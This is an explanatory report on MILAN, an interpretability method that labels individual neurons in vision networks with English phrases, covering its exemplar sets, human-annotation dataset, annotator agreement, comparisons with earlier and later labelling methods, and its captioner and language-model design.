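# Describing vision neurons in natural language with MILAN

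## Neurons, the images that activate them, and earlier ways of labelling them

MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons) is a method for describing what a single neuron in an image-processing network responds to, using a short English phrase, typically something like "grass around animals". Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, most of them at MIT, introduced it in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). The work belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Researchers in that field had already automated the labelling of neurons, but their programs chose from a list of labels fixed in advance, and MILAN was designed to work without one.

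Most of these networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer has a set of kernels, which are small grids of learned weights. The layer slides each kernel across its input and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. A large sum means that the patch resembles the pattern in the kernel. The sums from one kernel form a grid called an activation map, or channel, which shows roughly where in the image the pattern occurs. The last convolutional layer may have 256 channels in a small network and 2,048 in a large one. Each layer takes the previous layer's maps as input, so kernels deep in the network can respond to combinations of simpler patterns.

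*Feature Visualization*, an essay on making images that excite parts of a network, uses "neuron" only for a channel at one position in the image. In the literature on MILAN, a neuron, or unit, of a convolutional network is the whole channel, which makes sense because the same kernel is applied at every position. In transformers, the other family of networks that MILAN covers, a neuron is one hidden unit of a fully connected layer, which has no sliding kernel.

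This report refers repeatedly to a few networks and image collections. AlexNet, from 2012, is an early convolutional classifier with five convolutional layers. ResNet is a family of much deeper convolutional classifiers, such as ResNet18 and ResNet152, named for their number of layers. BigGAN is a convolutional network that generates images. DINO is a vision transformer trained on images without class labels. ImageNet contains photographs of objects, and classifiers are usually trained on a version with 1,000 classes. Places365 contains photographs of scenes, sorted into 365 categories.

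### Why describe single neurons

A trained network's weights are learned rather than set by hand, and reading them one at a time reveals very little. Single neurons are more promising because some respond to things people have words for. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gives examples from earlier work, including a unit that detects table lamps in a scene classifier and one that detects bicycle wheels in an object classifier. Training did not require these networks to break their task into nameable parts. Older tools such as saliency maps show which parts of an image influence a network's decision. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) contrasts these tools with the attempt to identify what each unit responds to.

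Bau and colleagues found that neurons are a better place to look for concepts than random directions are, at least in the one layer they tested this way. It was the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, and its 256 neurons are the axes of a 256-dimensional space. If every random direction in that space matched some recognisable concept, finding a concept that matched a single neuron would mean very little. To test this, they applied a random rotation to the layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all 256 neurons. The rotation destroys no information, since undoing it restores the network's original outputs, but the number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

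Being able to name a neuron doesn't show that it matters to the network's accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) recounts an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall classification than removing other units. Mu and Andreas (2020) also point out in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* that no method that examines neurons one at a time can detect a concept that the network spreads over several neurons.

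*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) broadens the definition of a unit to any scalar function of the network's input, including weighted combinations of neurons and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split a layer's activations into interpretable components. Hernandez and colleagues thought MILAN might extend to such combinations, because it needs only a way to find the inputs that a unit responds to most, but their experiments cover only channels and transformer hidden units.

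### The exemplar set

To get from a neuron to something a person could describe, one can show the network many images and keep those to which the neuron reacts. Hernandez and colleagues give this idea an exact form. Let fᵢ(x) be the activation of neuron i on input x. The exemplar set of the neuron is

Eᵢ = {x : fᵢ(x) > ηᵢ},

that is, all inputs on which the activation exceeds a threshold ηᵢ. For a convolutional neuron the input x is a patch of an image, as large as the neuron's receptive field (the area that can influence one position of its activation map).

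The first example in the MILAN paper is a neuron in a scene classifier that fires on patches of grass near animals but not on grass with no animals nearby. Its exemplar set therefore contains the first kind of patch but not the second, and "grass" alone would be a poor description of the set.

As defined, Eᵢ ranges over every possible patch, which is too many to search. In practice, a researcher runs a finite collection of probing images through the network, records the neuron's activation map for each, and keeps the 15 images that activate the neuron most. Each image comes with a mask marking where the activation exceeds ηᵢ, and "exemplar set" in practice means these 15 images and their masks. Hernandez and colleagues set ηᵢ to the "0.99 percentile" of the neuron's activations, presumably meaning the 0.99 quantile, so that only the strongest 1% of responses exceed it.

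The masks matter as much as the choice of images. A photograph of a field may contain sky, fence, animals and grass, and only the mask shows that the neuron fired on the grass. Hernandez and colleagues' project page for the paper also shows a ResNet unit that responds most to birds and poles, and a unit in AlexNet's second convolutional layer that responds most to horizontal lines along the lower boundary of objects. The lines would be very hard to guess from the whole photographs.

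All of this assumes that 15 images can represent a neuron. Hernandez and colleagues do not claim that they do so completely, but they defend the approach by pointing out that earlier studies got useful results from such regions alone, for instance in finding neurons that trigger particular class predictions. In the paper's impact statement, they call MILAN's descriptions "partial" and potentially "noisy", and acknowledge that explanations from top images have known shortcomings. For example, a neuron might fire hardest on birds and a little less hard on poles. If the probing images include enough birds, then birds fill all 15 places and the poles are left out, although the next layer of the network still receives the neuron's response to them.

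### Labels from a fixed vocabulary

Network Dissection (2017) treats labelling as a matching problem. Bau and colleagues first assembled Broden, a dataset that merges several collections of images that people had labelled. Its labels cover 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

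The method then runs every Broden image through the network. For each unit it finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the activations exceed, across all images and positions. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and cuts it off at the threshold, which leaves a mask M(x) of the regions where the unit fired. For each concept the dataset already supplies a mask L(x) of the regions that show it. The score of the pair is their intersection over union (IoU),

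IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|,

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over the images labelled for that category of concept. An IoU of 1 would mean that the unit fires on exactly the pixels that carry the label, and 0 that the two never overlap. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its best concept scores above 0.04, and that concept becomes its label.

A cutoff of 0.04 is stricter than it looks because the masks are tiny. If a unit fires on 0.5% of all pixels and grass covers 5% of them, then a unit that fires only on grass still scores just 0.1. The absolute score is therefore a poor measure of how good a label is. Bau and colleagues also showed raters 15 images with the most activating regions highlighted and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. Among units for which people had already agreed on an interpretation, raters accepted 71% of the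 method's labels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The early layers respond to simple colours, edges and textures, and Broden had too few words for them.

A single label can also be too narrow. Mu and Andreas examined the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places365. Network Dissection labels one of these units "bullring", but it fires on many kinds of sports grounds. Their method, Compositional Explanations, keeps the masks and the IoU score but lets the label be a logical formula built from concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try, so the program uses beam search. It starts with the best single concepts, extends each with one more concept, scores the results and keeps the ten best formulas for the next round. For the "bullring" unit,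 it found a formula that includes pitches, courts and baseball grounds but excludes football fields. The unit's IoU rose from 0.05 with the single word to 0.17 with a formula of ten concepts. The mean IoU across the layer rose from 0.059 to 0.099.

These are real gains, but the formulas can only combine words that are already on the list. Another unit in the same network received the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The images make it clear that the unit detects vertical rails, which cradles, buses and fire escapes all have. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so no search could have found the right description. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 88 had learned some meaningful combination of concepts. For 28 of those 88, the words in the formula had no obvious connection in meaning, even though the images had something visible in common.

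The grass neuron would pose a different problem, because the formulas apply to one pixel at a time. "Grass AND sheep" picks out pixels that are both grass and sheep, and there are practically none. A label for the whole scene, such as a pasture, might come closer. But AND, OR and NOT cannot express "near", and Mu and Andreas left spatial relations such as ABOVE and BELOW to future work. Both methods also depend on images that people have segmented and labelled. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate textual explanations of neurons, describes both methods as applicable mainly to convolutional neurons.

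Later papers extend the work on formulas. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) gives the activation mask an upper as well as a lower threshold, so that weaker responses can be explained separately. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) addresses the reliance on a fixed word list. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses the problem that an ordinary beam search can miss the best formula.

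In 2022, MILAN replaced the formulas with ordinary English. In the MILAN paper's own comparison, its descriptions agreed better with human ones than the labels from either earlier method did. The drawback, which Mu and Andreas had pointed out two years earlier, is that a sentence from a language-generating model comes from a black box that may itself be wrong, whereas a logical formula refers directly to labelled data and comes with an explicit score. The MILAN paper, which Jacob Andreas also co-wrote, acknowledges that its labels come from another learned model, which may behave unexpectedly on inputs far from its training data.

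### MILAN in four steps

1. Run the probing images through a network and assemble an exemplar set for each neuron.
2. Ask people to describe what the highlighted regions have in common, for neurons from seven "seed" networks. The resulting dataset is MILANNOTATIONS.
3. Train two models on these descriptions. The captioner, p(d|E), estimates how likely a person is to describe the exemplar set E with the phrase d. The description prior, p(d), estimates how likely a person is to use that phrase for any neuron at all.
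4. For a new neuron, search for a phrase that is much more probable under the captioner than under the prior. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is the pointwise mutual information that gives the method its name.

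## The human annotations and how far annotators agree

MILAN's captioner and description prior learn all their words from one dataset, MILANNOTATIONS. Hernandez and colleagues collected it because they thought no existing caption dataset was suitable. The captioner has to describe what regions from several images have in common, which may be a colour or an edge rather than an object. The large captioning datasets of the time, such as MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, pair a single image with a sentence about the whole scene. Hernandez and colleagues also cite a study by Laina and colleagues, in which an off-the-shelf captioning model's descriptions of image clusters missed low-level visual similarities.

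### Collecting the captions

The image regions in MILANNOTATIONS are the exemplar sets of real neurons from seven seed networks. Hernandez and colleagues chose this source so that the training regions would resemble those MILAN has to describe later.

| Seed network | Trained on | Layers | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | convolutional layers 1–5 | 1,152 |
| AlexNet | Places365 | convolutional layers 1–5 | 1,376 |
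| ResNet152 | ImageNet | first convolutional layer, residual layers 1–4 | 3,904 |
| ResNet152 | Places365 | first convolutional layer, residual layers 1–4 | 3,904 |
| BigGAN | ImageNet | residual layers 0–5 | 3,744 |
| BigGAN | Places365 | residual layers 0–5 | 4,992 |
| DINO | ImageNet | fully connected layers 1–12, first 100 units of each | 1,200 |
| Total | | | 20,272 |

A residual layer consists of short stacks of convolutions, and the network adds each stack's output to its input. The two image generators supply 43% of the units and the only transformer supplies 6%, so the dataset mostly reflects convolutional networks.

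Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, described each unit. Each worker saw the 15 images with the active regions highlighted and had to summarise everything inside those regions in one sentence. Workers were told that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things. They were also told not to mention that they were describing highlighted regions, presumably to keep such wording out of the training text.

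The instructions use the word "everything", so a worker who sees eight birds and seven poles should write "birds and poles", even though birds are more common. But this also encourages workers to list objects when a more abstract description would be better, and some captions are lists.

Workers needed at least 100 approved tasks on the site and an acceptance rate of at least 95%. They also had to pass a short test by picking the best description for each of two neurons from VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier that is not in the dataset. Passing shows that a worker can recognise a good description, which is easier than writing one. Workers earned $0.08 per caption, and each caption took about 30 seconds in early trials, which works out at $9.60 an hour. At three captions per unit, the dataset has 60,816 captions, which represent roughly 500 hours of work and $4,900 in pay.

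Sources differ slightly on the size of the dataset. On their project page, Hernandez and colleagues give 17,000 neurons, three workers for each and "nearly 60,000 descriptions", but three times 17,000 is only 51,000. A review of the submitted version from November 2021 already mentions 20,000 units, which is evidence against 17,000 being the count from an earlier version of the paper. The review is reproduced in *SC4ANM* (2025), a study of how to predict the novelty of academic papers. *DeViL* (2023), which presents a later method for turning visual features into text, gives "over 50k" descriptions, which is compatible with either count. None of these sources explains the difference. The figure of 20,272 is better to use because the paper's counts for individual layers add up to it exactly.

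### What people wrote

The captions average 4.5 words and contain 4,597 distinct words, compared with fewer than 1,400 labels in Broden. The workers could also combine words freely, so they could describe properties that a list of objects, textures and colours has no entry for, such as being one of a pair. For one unit in the third residual layer of a ResNet152, they wrote "objects that are in pairs", "the edge of two round things next to each other" and "two of the same object next to each other".

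Hernandez and colleagues report that annotators used more adjectives for layers close to the image and more nouns for layers far from it. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, adjectives fall from 24.3% of words in the first layer to 10.2% in the fifth, while nouns rise from 37.5% to 46.0%. A generator turns a code into an image, so its last layers are closest to the image. In the BigGAN trained on ImageNet, adjectives rise from 7.8% in the first layer to 22.8% in the last. This fits the usual view that layers near the image respond to colour and texture, and distant layers to objects and scenes.

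Adjectives follow the same pattern in all three networks trained on Places365. From the first layer to the last, their share falls from 26.8% to 17.6% in AlexNet and from 11.1% to 5.5% in ResNet152, and rises from 5.4% to 13.5% in BigGAN. The pattern is weak in the ResNet152 trained on ImageNet, where the share stays between 8.6% and 12.7% in every layer, and in DINO, where it goes up and down with no clear direction. Nouns are less regular. In the BigGAN trained on ImageNet, for example, their share is almost the same in the first and last layers. Caption length has no consistent trend either.

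Prepositions make up roughly 8% to 16% of the words in the annotations for the convolutional networks. Some express spatial relations such as "next to", which the logical formulas could not express. Others don't describe a position, such as "of" in "the legs of animals", which only indicates whose legs they are.

### BERTScore

Hernandez and colleagues measure how similar two captions are with a score that Zhang, Kishore and colleagues introduced in *BERTScore* (2019). Many older scores count the words or word sequences that two texts share, so they can misjudge similarity when people say the same thing in different words. Zhang and colleagues show that two of these scores rate "people like visiting places abroad" as a closer match to "people like foreign cars" than "consumers prefer imported cars".

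BERTScore compares meanings instead. It first splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model such as BERT then turns each token into a vector that depends on the words around it. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Suppose the reference text has tokens x₁ to xₖ and the candidate text has tokens y₁ to yₘ. Every token is matched with the most similar token in the other text, and the score averages these best matches:

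Precision = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ sim(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Recall = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2 × Precision × Recall / (Precision + Recall)

Precision is low if the candidate contains something the reference lacks, and recall is low if the candidate omits something in the reference. F1 combines the two. Swapping the texts swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, which is convenient for comparing two annotators, since neither caption is more correct than the other.

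In an example with made-up similarities, the reference is "animal legs" and the candidate is "legs of birds". "Legs" matches "legs" at 0.95, "birds" matches "animal" at 0.90, and the best match for "of" is 0.80. Precision averages the scores of the candidate's three words, which gives (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.883. Recall averages only the scores of the reference's two words, "animal" and "legs", which gives (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.925. F1 is 0.904.

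That looks like near-perfect agreement, but it isn't. In practice the similarities fall in a narrow range, so even unrelated texts can score high. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version. They pair up random sentences from a large collection of web text, a million pairs for each language and model, and take the average score as a baseline b. The rescaled score is

(F1 − b) / (1 − b),

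which puts an average random pair at 0 and identical texts at 1. If b were 0.84, the example would drop from 0.904 to about 0.40. Rescaling is linear, so it doesn't change which of two systems scores higher. There is also an optional weighting that makes rare words count for more, which in the example would reduce the influence of "of".

### How far the annotators agree

Hernandez and colleagues report the average BERTScore between captions that different people wrote for the same unit. The caption lengths below are averages of their per-layer figures, weighted by the number of units in each layer.

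| Seed network | Agreement | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places365 | .27 | 4.5 |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | .26 | 3.6 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .25 | 5.4 |
| BigGAN, Places365 | .24 | 4.3 |
| DINO, ImageNet | .23 | 3.8 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | .21 | 4.6 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | .17 | 5.2 |

These agreement scores are almost certainly rescaled, although the paper doesn't specify this. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) reports a BERTScore of 0.82 between MILAN's labels for output neurons and the class names, which looks unrescaled. If the agreement scores are rescaled, two captions of the same unit typically score only about a fifth or a quarter of the way from a random pair of sentences to a perfect match.

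This is low, though it is hard to tell how low. The baseline comes from ordinary web sentences, whereas the captions are short phrases about things in pictures, so two captions of entirely different neurons might score somewhat above or below 0. The natural comparison would be the average score between captions of different neurons, which Hernandez and colleagues don't report.

One reason for low agreement is that some neurons have no clear meaning, or at least none that people can see in 15 images. Hernandez and colleagues favour this explanation for the differences between networks, noting that some models have clearer exemplars than others. The range of words people used gives it some support. The deepest annotated layer of the ResNet152 trained on Places365 and the first layer of the BigGAN trained on the same dataset each have 2,048 units, but people used 1,970 distinct words for the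 ResNet layer and only 1,062 for the BigGAN layer. Agreement is also lower for the ResNet as a whole. But the ResNet units may respond to a wider range of things, each of them clear. Caption length explains less, since the AlexNet trained on ImageNet has the longest captions and one of the highest agreement scores.

People may also see the same thing and describe it differently. For one unit in the deepest layer of the ResNet152 trained on ImageNet, the three captions are "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". The first worker listed what was in the regions, the second named the shape they share, and the third picked out one kind of object, perhaps the most striking. Someone who sees the images could easily accept the first two captions, though they share no words. BERTScore can give credit for words with similar meanings, such as "foreign" and "imported", but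 it compares only the text of the captions, so it cannot take into account that the chains and snakes in the images are both long and thin.

Other captions differ mainly in detail. A unit in AlexNet's second layer got "red objects", "bright red and yellow objects" and "bright glowing areas that include yellow". It isn't clear whether the first worker missed the yellow or thought it too minor to mention.

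Asking people whether they accept each other's captions would help. In the Network Dissection study, raters accepted most human labels, but only for units whose meaning people had already agreed on. Accepting a caption is much easier than coming up with the same one, so a large majority of the captions in MILANNOTATIONS could be accurate despite the low agreement scores.

High agreement wouldn't guarantee good captions either. Hernandez and colleagues mention a unit in AlexNet's third layer that responds specifically to text on screens, but one human caption for it was just "text". If all three workers had written "text", they would have agreed perfectly on a description that was too broad. Hernandez and colleagues say that many of the human descriptions are accurate but generic, which is why MILAN doesn't simply produce the caption a person would be most likely to write.

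Disagreement is a more serious problem when the captions are used to judge labelling methods. Bai and colleagues compared the labels from several methods with the captions in MILANNOTATIONS and found that giving every neuron the same label, "depictions", scored better than any of the methods. They blame noise and disagreement between annotators, which lower the similarity scores of specific labels and favour generic ones, and conclude that the dataset is unreliable as ground truth for comparing methods.

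Bai and colleagues were proposing a competing method, but their objection is strong. If a constant label scores highest on a benchmark, the benchmark can't show that one method describes neurons better than another. The captions may still be accurate, because the result could come from differences in their wording and a score that compares only text. For example, a vague word like "depictions" can be moderately close to all three captions of the snake unit, while "long, thin objects" is close to only one. *DeViL* adds that small differences in BERTScore can still indicate a reliable ranking, but that doesn't help much if the ranking puts "depictions" first.

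Disagreement between annotators is less harmful for training, because the captioner has to learn the whole range of descriptions that people might give, and three different captions for one unit show part of that range. With only three captions per unit, it has to learn most of the range from other units with similar images.

### Describing neurons without a special dataset

Hernandez and colleagues were right about the captioning datasets of 2022, but a purpose-built dataset may no longer be necessary, because general models can now do most of what the workers did. Describe-and-Dissect, the method of Bai and colleagues, involves no training. BLIP, a general captioning model, describes each of a neuron's top images separately, and the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo then looks for what the captions have in common. The only human descriptions of shared features in the process are two worked examples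 in the prompt, such as "multicolored textiles" for a set of captions about fabrics and backgrounds. In Bai and colleagues' own study, raters preferred the resulting labels to MILAN's.

This avoids the first half of the original problem, that ordinary captions describe one image at a time. The second half is that they describe the whole scene, so Bai and colleagues add crops of the most active regions to the probing images. The crops help but sometimes remove too much. For one early unit, they suggested only the colour blue, whereas the full images suggested something aquatic. BLIP's captions also contain a lot of irrelevant detail, which GPT-3.5 has to strip out.

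A more recent neuroscience paper, *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026), described 438 neurons in macaque V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, and 205 in V4, an intermediate visual area. Because a monkey can view only a limited number of images, the researchers used "digital twins", networks trained to predict how strongly each recorded neuron would respond to an image. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet images through the twins and selected the 15 that activated each neuron most. For neurons with enough baseline activity to make suppression meaningful, they also selected the 15 that activated each one least.

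Lad and colleagues first prompted Gemini 3.0 Pro, a general model from Google, to write a detailed paragraph about each image separately. Each paragraph was to give exact colours, textures, positions and lighting, and to describe only what was visible inside a circular mask. Gemini then received the paragraphs without the images and generated a hypothesis about what excites or suppresses the neuron. Lad and colleagues used this intermediate text because such models are poor at comparing many images at once, especially when the images share an orientation or a contour rather than an object. The difficulty that Hernandez and colleagues identified therefore partly remained in 2026.

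Unlike MILANNOTATIONS, the study also checks whether a description predicts the neuron's response to new images. Gemini turned each hypothesis into 15 prompts, and the image generator Imagen 4.0 produced pictures from them. Lad and colleagues tried versions of each picture that were rotated by any angle and slightly shifted and rescaled. They kept the version to which the digital twin responded most strongly, or most weakly for suppression. For comparison, they put randomly chosen photographs through the same search.

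In V4, the best generated image produced a response above the 95th percentile of responses to natural images for 96.1% of neurons, compared with 8.8% for random photographs. For suppression, responses fell below the 5th percentile in 97.6% of the V4 neurons tested, compared with 13.3% for random photographs. Excitation worked equally well in V1 (96.1%, compared with 8.1% for random photographs), but suppression worked for only 56.6% of neurons, compared with 23.5% for random photographs. V1 neurons respond to oriented edges and fine patterns, the kind of detail ordinary captions leave out. Gemini's hypotheses mentioned these features even though it had no training on descriptions of neurons.

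The evidence is limited because the check used digital twins, not live animals, and counted only the best image for each neuron, so a description could pass even if many of its images failed. Hypotheses often left out where in the image a feature should be, or at what size and angle, and the search over rotations and positions made up for this. Lad and colleagues also point out that every stage, from training the models to choosing images for screening, used ImageNet-like photographs, so their results may not carry over to other kinds of images. They developed the hypothesis prompt by trial and error on a small set of held-out V4 neurons and did not test how much the results depend on its wording. They also did not compare Gemini's descriptions with MILAN's or with human ones, so the study shows that a general model can describe visual neurons usefully, but not that it does so better than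 a model trained on human captions.

Neither of these methods replaces MILANNOTATIONS as a large sample of what people write about neurons, which MILAN's description prior needs. A general captioning model learns from descriptions of ordinary photographs, in which a phrase like "the edges of objects" is probably rare. The phrase may be quite common in descriptions of neurons, and MILAN should then count it as less informative.

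## The captioning model and the language model

MILAN computes p(d|E) with a captioner and p(d) with a description prior. The two are separate networks, and only the captioner receives images. Hernandez and colleagues adapted the captioner from a well-known model that describes single photographs. Most of their changes affect how the network takes in images rather than how it generates text.

### The original model for single photographs

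In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) presented a captioning network with an encoder that turns a photograph into numbers and a decoder that turns those numbers into a caption. Their encoder is an ImageNet classifier from the VGG family. They take from it a feature map with 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels, and treat the map as a list of 196 vectors, each describing the part of the image around one position. Earlier captioning networks often compressed the whole image into a single vector, which can lose details that a richer caption would mention.

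The decoder is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of network that produces one word at a time and carries information from each step to the next. It stores this information in two vectors, a memory and a hidden state. Learned gates control how much of the memory to erase, how much new information to add and how much of the result to pass on to the hidden state.

Before each word, the decoder gives every position in the image a weight based on the vector for that position and the current hidden state. It then uses the weighted average of the 196 vectors to choose the word. The "attend" in the title refers to this weighting. Because the hidden state changes after each word, the weights change too. In a caption like "a dog is standing on a hardwood floor", the weight might be mostly on the dog at the second word and on the floorboards at the last. Xu and colleagues also trained a version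 that picks one position at random, using the weights as probabilities. MILAN uses the averaging version, which is easier to train.

### From places in one image to fifteen images

The decoder takes a list of vectors, which don't have to come from a single image. Hernandez and colleagues therefore kept the decoder but gave it a list with one vector for each of the 15 exemplar images.

Their encoder is a ResNet101 trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and its weights stay frozen while the decoder learns. Neuron descriptions can be about colours and edges as well as objects and scenes, so the features come from five depths of the network: the first convolutional layer and each of the four residual stages. For an exemplar image xⱼ with activation mask mⱼ, the procedure is:

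1. Run the whole image through the ResNet and keep the output at each of the five depths.
2. Resize the mask to the height and width of each output by bilinear interpolation, which can produce values between 0 and 1 at the edges of a region.
3. Multiply every channel of the output by the resized mask, position by position.
4. Add up the products over all positions, which leaves one number per channel.
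5. Join the numbers from the five depths into a single vector vⱼ.

If g(p) is the value of one channel at position p and m̃(p) is the resized mask at that position, the entry for that channel is

Σₚ m̃(p) × g(p).

As an example, take a channel whose output is a 2-by-2 map with 4 and 1 in the top row and 0 and 2 in the bottom row. Suppose the neuron's mask is a 4-by-4 grid that covers the whole top-left quarter of the image and half of the top-right quarter. Resizing gives 1 and 0.5 in the top row and 0 and 0 in the bottom row. The entry is then

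(1 × 4) + (0.5 × 1) + (0 × 0) + (0 × 2) = 4.5.

The 2 in the bottom right contributes nothing, because the neuron didn't fire there.

The five depths have 64, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, so each image becomes a vector with

64 + 256 + 512 + 1,024 + 2,048 = 3,904

entries. This is also the number of units that people described in each ResNet152, because the two networks have the same number of channels at these depths. Just over half of the entries come from the last stage, where features tend to relate to objects.

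### How the decoder produces a description

At step t the decoder compares its previous hidden state, h, with each of the 15 image vectors:

eₜⱼ = w · tanh(W vⱼ + U h)

αₜⱼ = exp(eₜⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₜₖ)

zₜ = Σⱼ αₜⱼ vⱼ

The learned matrices W and U convert the image vector and the hidden state into vectors of 512 numbers so that the decoder can add them, which is why this form of attention is called additive. The learned vector w reduces the result to a single score. The second line turns the 15 scores into weights that sum to 1, and the third line computes the weighted average of the image vectors. The decoder then rescales this average by a number it computes from the hidden state, a step that Hernandez and colleagues kept from the original model.

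The LSTM combines the average with the previous word, represented as a vector of 128 numbers, and updates its hidden state of 512 numbers. It uses the updated state to compute a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The first hidden state depends on the unweighted average of all 15 image vectors, so the whole exemplar set can influence even the first word.

For a neuron that responds to birds and poles, the decoder could give most weight to the bird images before writing "birds" and to the pole images before writing "poles". In the original model, Xu and colleagues could overlay the weights on the photograph and often see why a caption was wrong. MILAN's weights apply only to whole images, so they could show which exemplars led to a word, but not which part of an exemplar.

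The probability of a whole description is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

p(d|E) = Πₜ p(wordₜ | earlier words, E).

Suppose the captioner gives "animal" a probability of 0.05 as the first word, "legs" a probability of 0.4 after "animal", and the end of the description a probability of 0.5 after that. Then "animal legs" has a probability of 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01. Every extra word multiplies the total by a number below 1, so long descriptions usually have low probabilities even when they are accurate. Hernandez and colleagues also stop the decoder after 15 steps, which is plenty for most neurons, given that people's descriptions averaged 4.5 words.

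### Training the captioner

During training, the decoder receives an exemplar set and the beginning of a human caption, and predicts the next word. The loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder assigned to the word the person used. Hernandez and colleagues trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.001 and with 64 examples per update. They also used dropout, which sets a random half of the hidden state to zero before each prediction and discourages the network from memorising its training captions.

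To the cross-entropy they added a penalty from the original model:

λ Σⱼ (1 − Σₜ αₜⱼ)².

Here λ is 1, and is unrelated to the λ in MILAN's weighted PMI. The penalty is smallest when each item's weights sum to 1 over the whole caption. Xu and colleagues used the penalty to make the decoder draw on every part of a photograph, and found that it improved their scores and led to richer captions.

In MILAN the items are images. A four-word caption takes five steps, including the end marker, so the decoder has a total weight of 5 to distribute among 15 images. If it puts all the weight on one image, the penalty is 30. If it puts all the weight for each step on a different image, the penalty is 10. If it spreads the weight evenly, the penalty falls to 6.7, the lowest value possible. The penalty pushes the decoder to use the whole exemplar set, which suits the task of describing what the images have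 in common. This calculation uses only the formula and doesn't show how much the penalty improves MILAN's descriptions.

Hernandez and colleagues held out 10% of the training data to decide when to stop training. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), they generated captions for the held-out neurons and computed BLEU, a score based on how many word sequences a generated caption shares with human ones. They stopped training when BLEU had not improved for four epochs, or after 100 epochs. When they trained on neurons from a single network, they waited ten epochs instead of four because training was unstable with so little data.

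The choice of BLEU also comes from Xu and colleagues, who noticed that BLEU and the probability of the held-out captions were no longer correlated late in training. They only wanted good captions, so this was a good reason to rely on BLEU. It is less obviously right for MILAN, which also compares the captioner's probabilities with the prior's. BLEU depends only on the captioner's wording. A network trained past its lowest held-out loss may still produce better wording, but its probabilities often become too extreme. Hernandez and colleagues evaluated MILAN's descriptions but not the probabilities behind them, so it is hard to tell whether this causes any errors.

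### The description prior

The prior is a language model trained only on the text of MILANNOTATIONS. It is an LSTM with two layers, the second of which takes the first one's output as its input. Its word vectors have 128 numbers and its hidden states have 512, the same as in the captioner. It computes the probability of a description in the same way, word by word, but with no images to go on:

p(d) = Πₜ p(wordₜ | earlier words).

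Hernandez and colleagues again used dropout and held out 10% of the data, but for the language model they used the held-out loss instead of BLEU to decide when to stop training. Loss is the better criterion for a model used only for its probabilities. However, they therefore chose the two networks by different criteria, even though MILAN subtracts one network's log probability from the other's.

The prior captures what people wrote about neurons in the seven seed networks, although it is meant to capture what they would write about any neuron. *MAMI* (Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa et al., 2024), an attempt to improve the captioner, lists the ten most frequent words in the captions for each of three networks trained on Places365. The words include "objects", "colored", "white" and "lines" for AlexNet, and "items", "merchandise" and "store" for BigGAN. This BigGAN supplies about a quarter of all the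 units in MILANNOTATIONS, so the prior probably assigns a fairly high probability to "merchandise", even though the word would be a surprising and informative description of a neuron in a network that classifies animals.

In probability theory, p(d) is the average of p(d|E) over all exemplar sets, weighted by how common each set is, but MILAN doesn't enforce this. Two networks trained separately on the same captions should come close to satisfying it if both fit the data well, but they aren't guaranteed to. Computing the prior by averaging the captioner's probabilities over many neurons would keep p(d) and p(d|E) consistent, but it would take thousands of captioner runs for each candidate description, whereas the separate language model needs only one run.

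*CoSy* describes both networks' reliance on MILANNOTATIONS as a limitation for tasks that the dataset doesn't cover, because people would have to describe more neurons to extend the method.

### What the image vectors keep and lose

Hernandez and colleagues explain why they combined several depths and applied the mask but say little about the side effects. Most of the following points are inferences from the pooling formula.

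The vectors retain little information about position within an image. In the 2-by-2 example, moving the top row and its mask values to the bottom leaves the sum at 4.5. If one neuron fires only on blue patches at the top of an image and another only on similar patches at the bottom, their exemplars produce nearly the same vectors, apart from any traces of position in the ResNet's features. The captioner would therefore have little basis for distinguishing "the top of the picture" from "the bottom of the picture".

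Information about local arrangement can survive because a single value deep in the ResNet depends on a large patch of the image and can respond to one thing being next to another. This may be why MILAN can produce a description such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", which describes an edge's position on an object rather than in the photograph.

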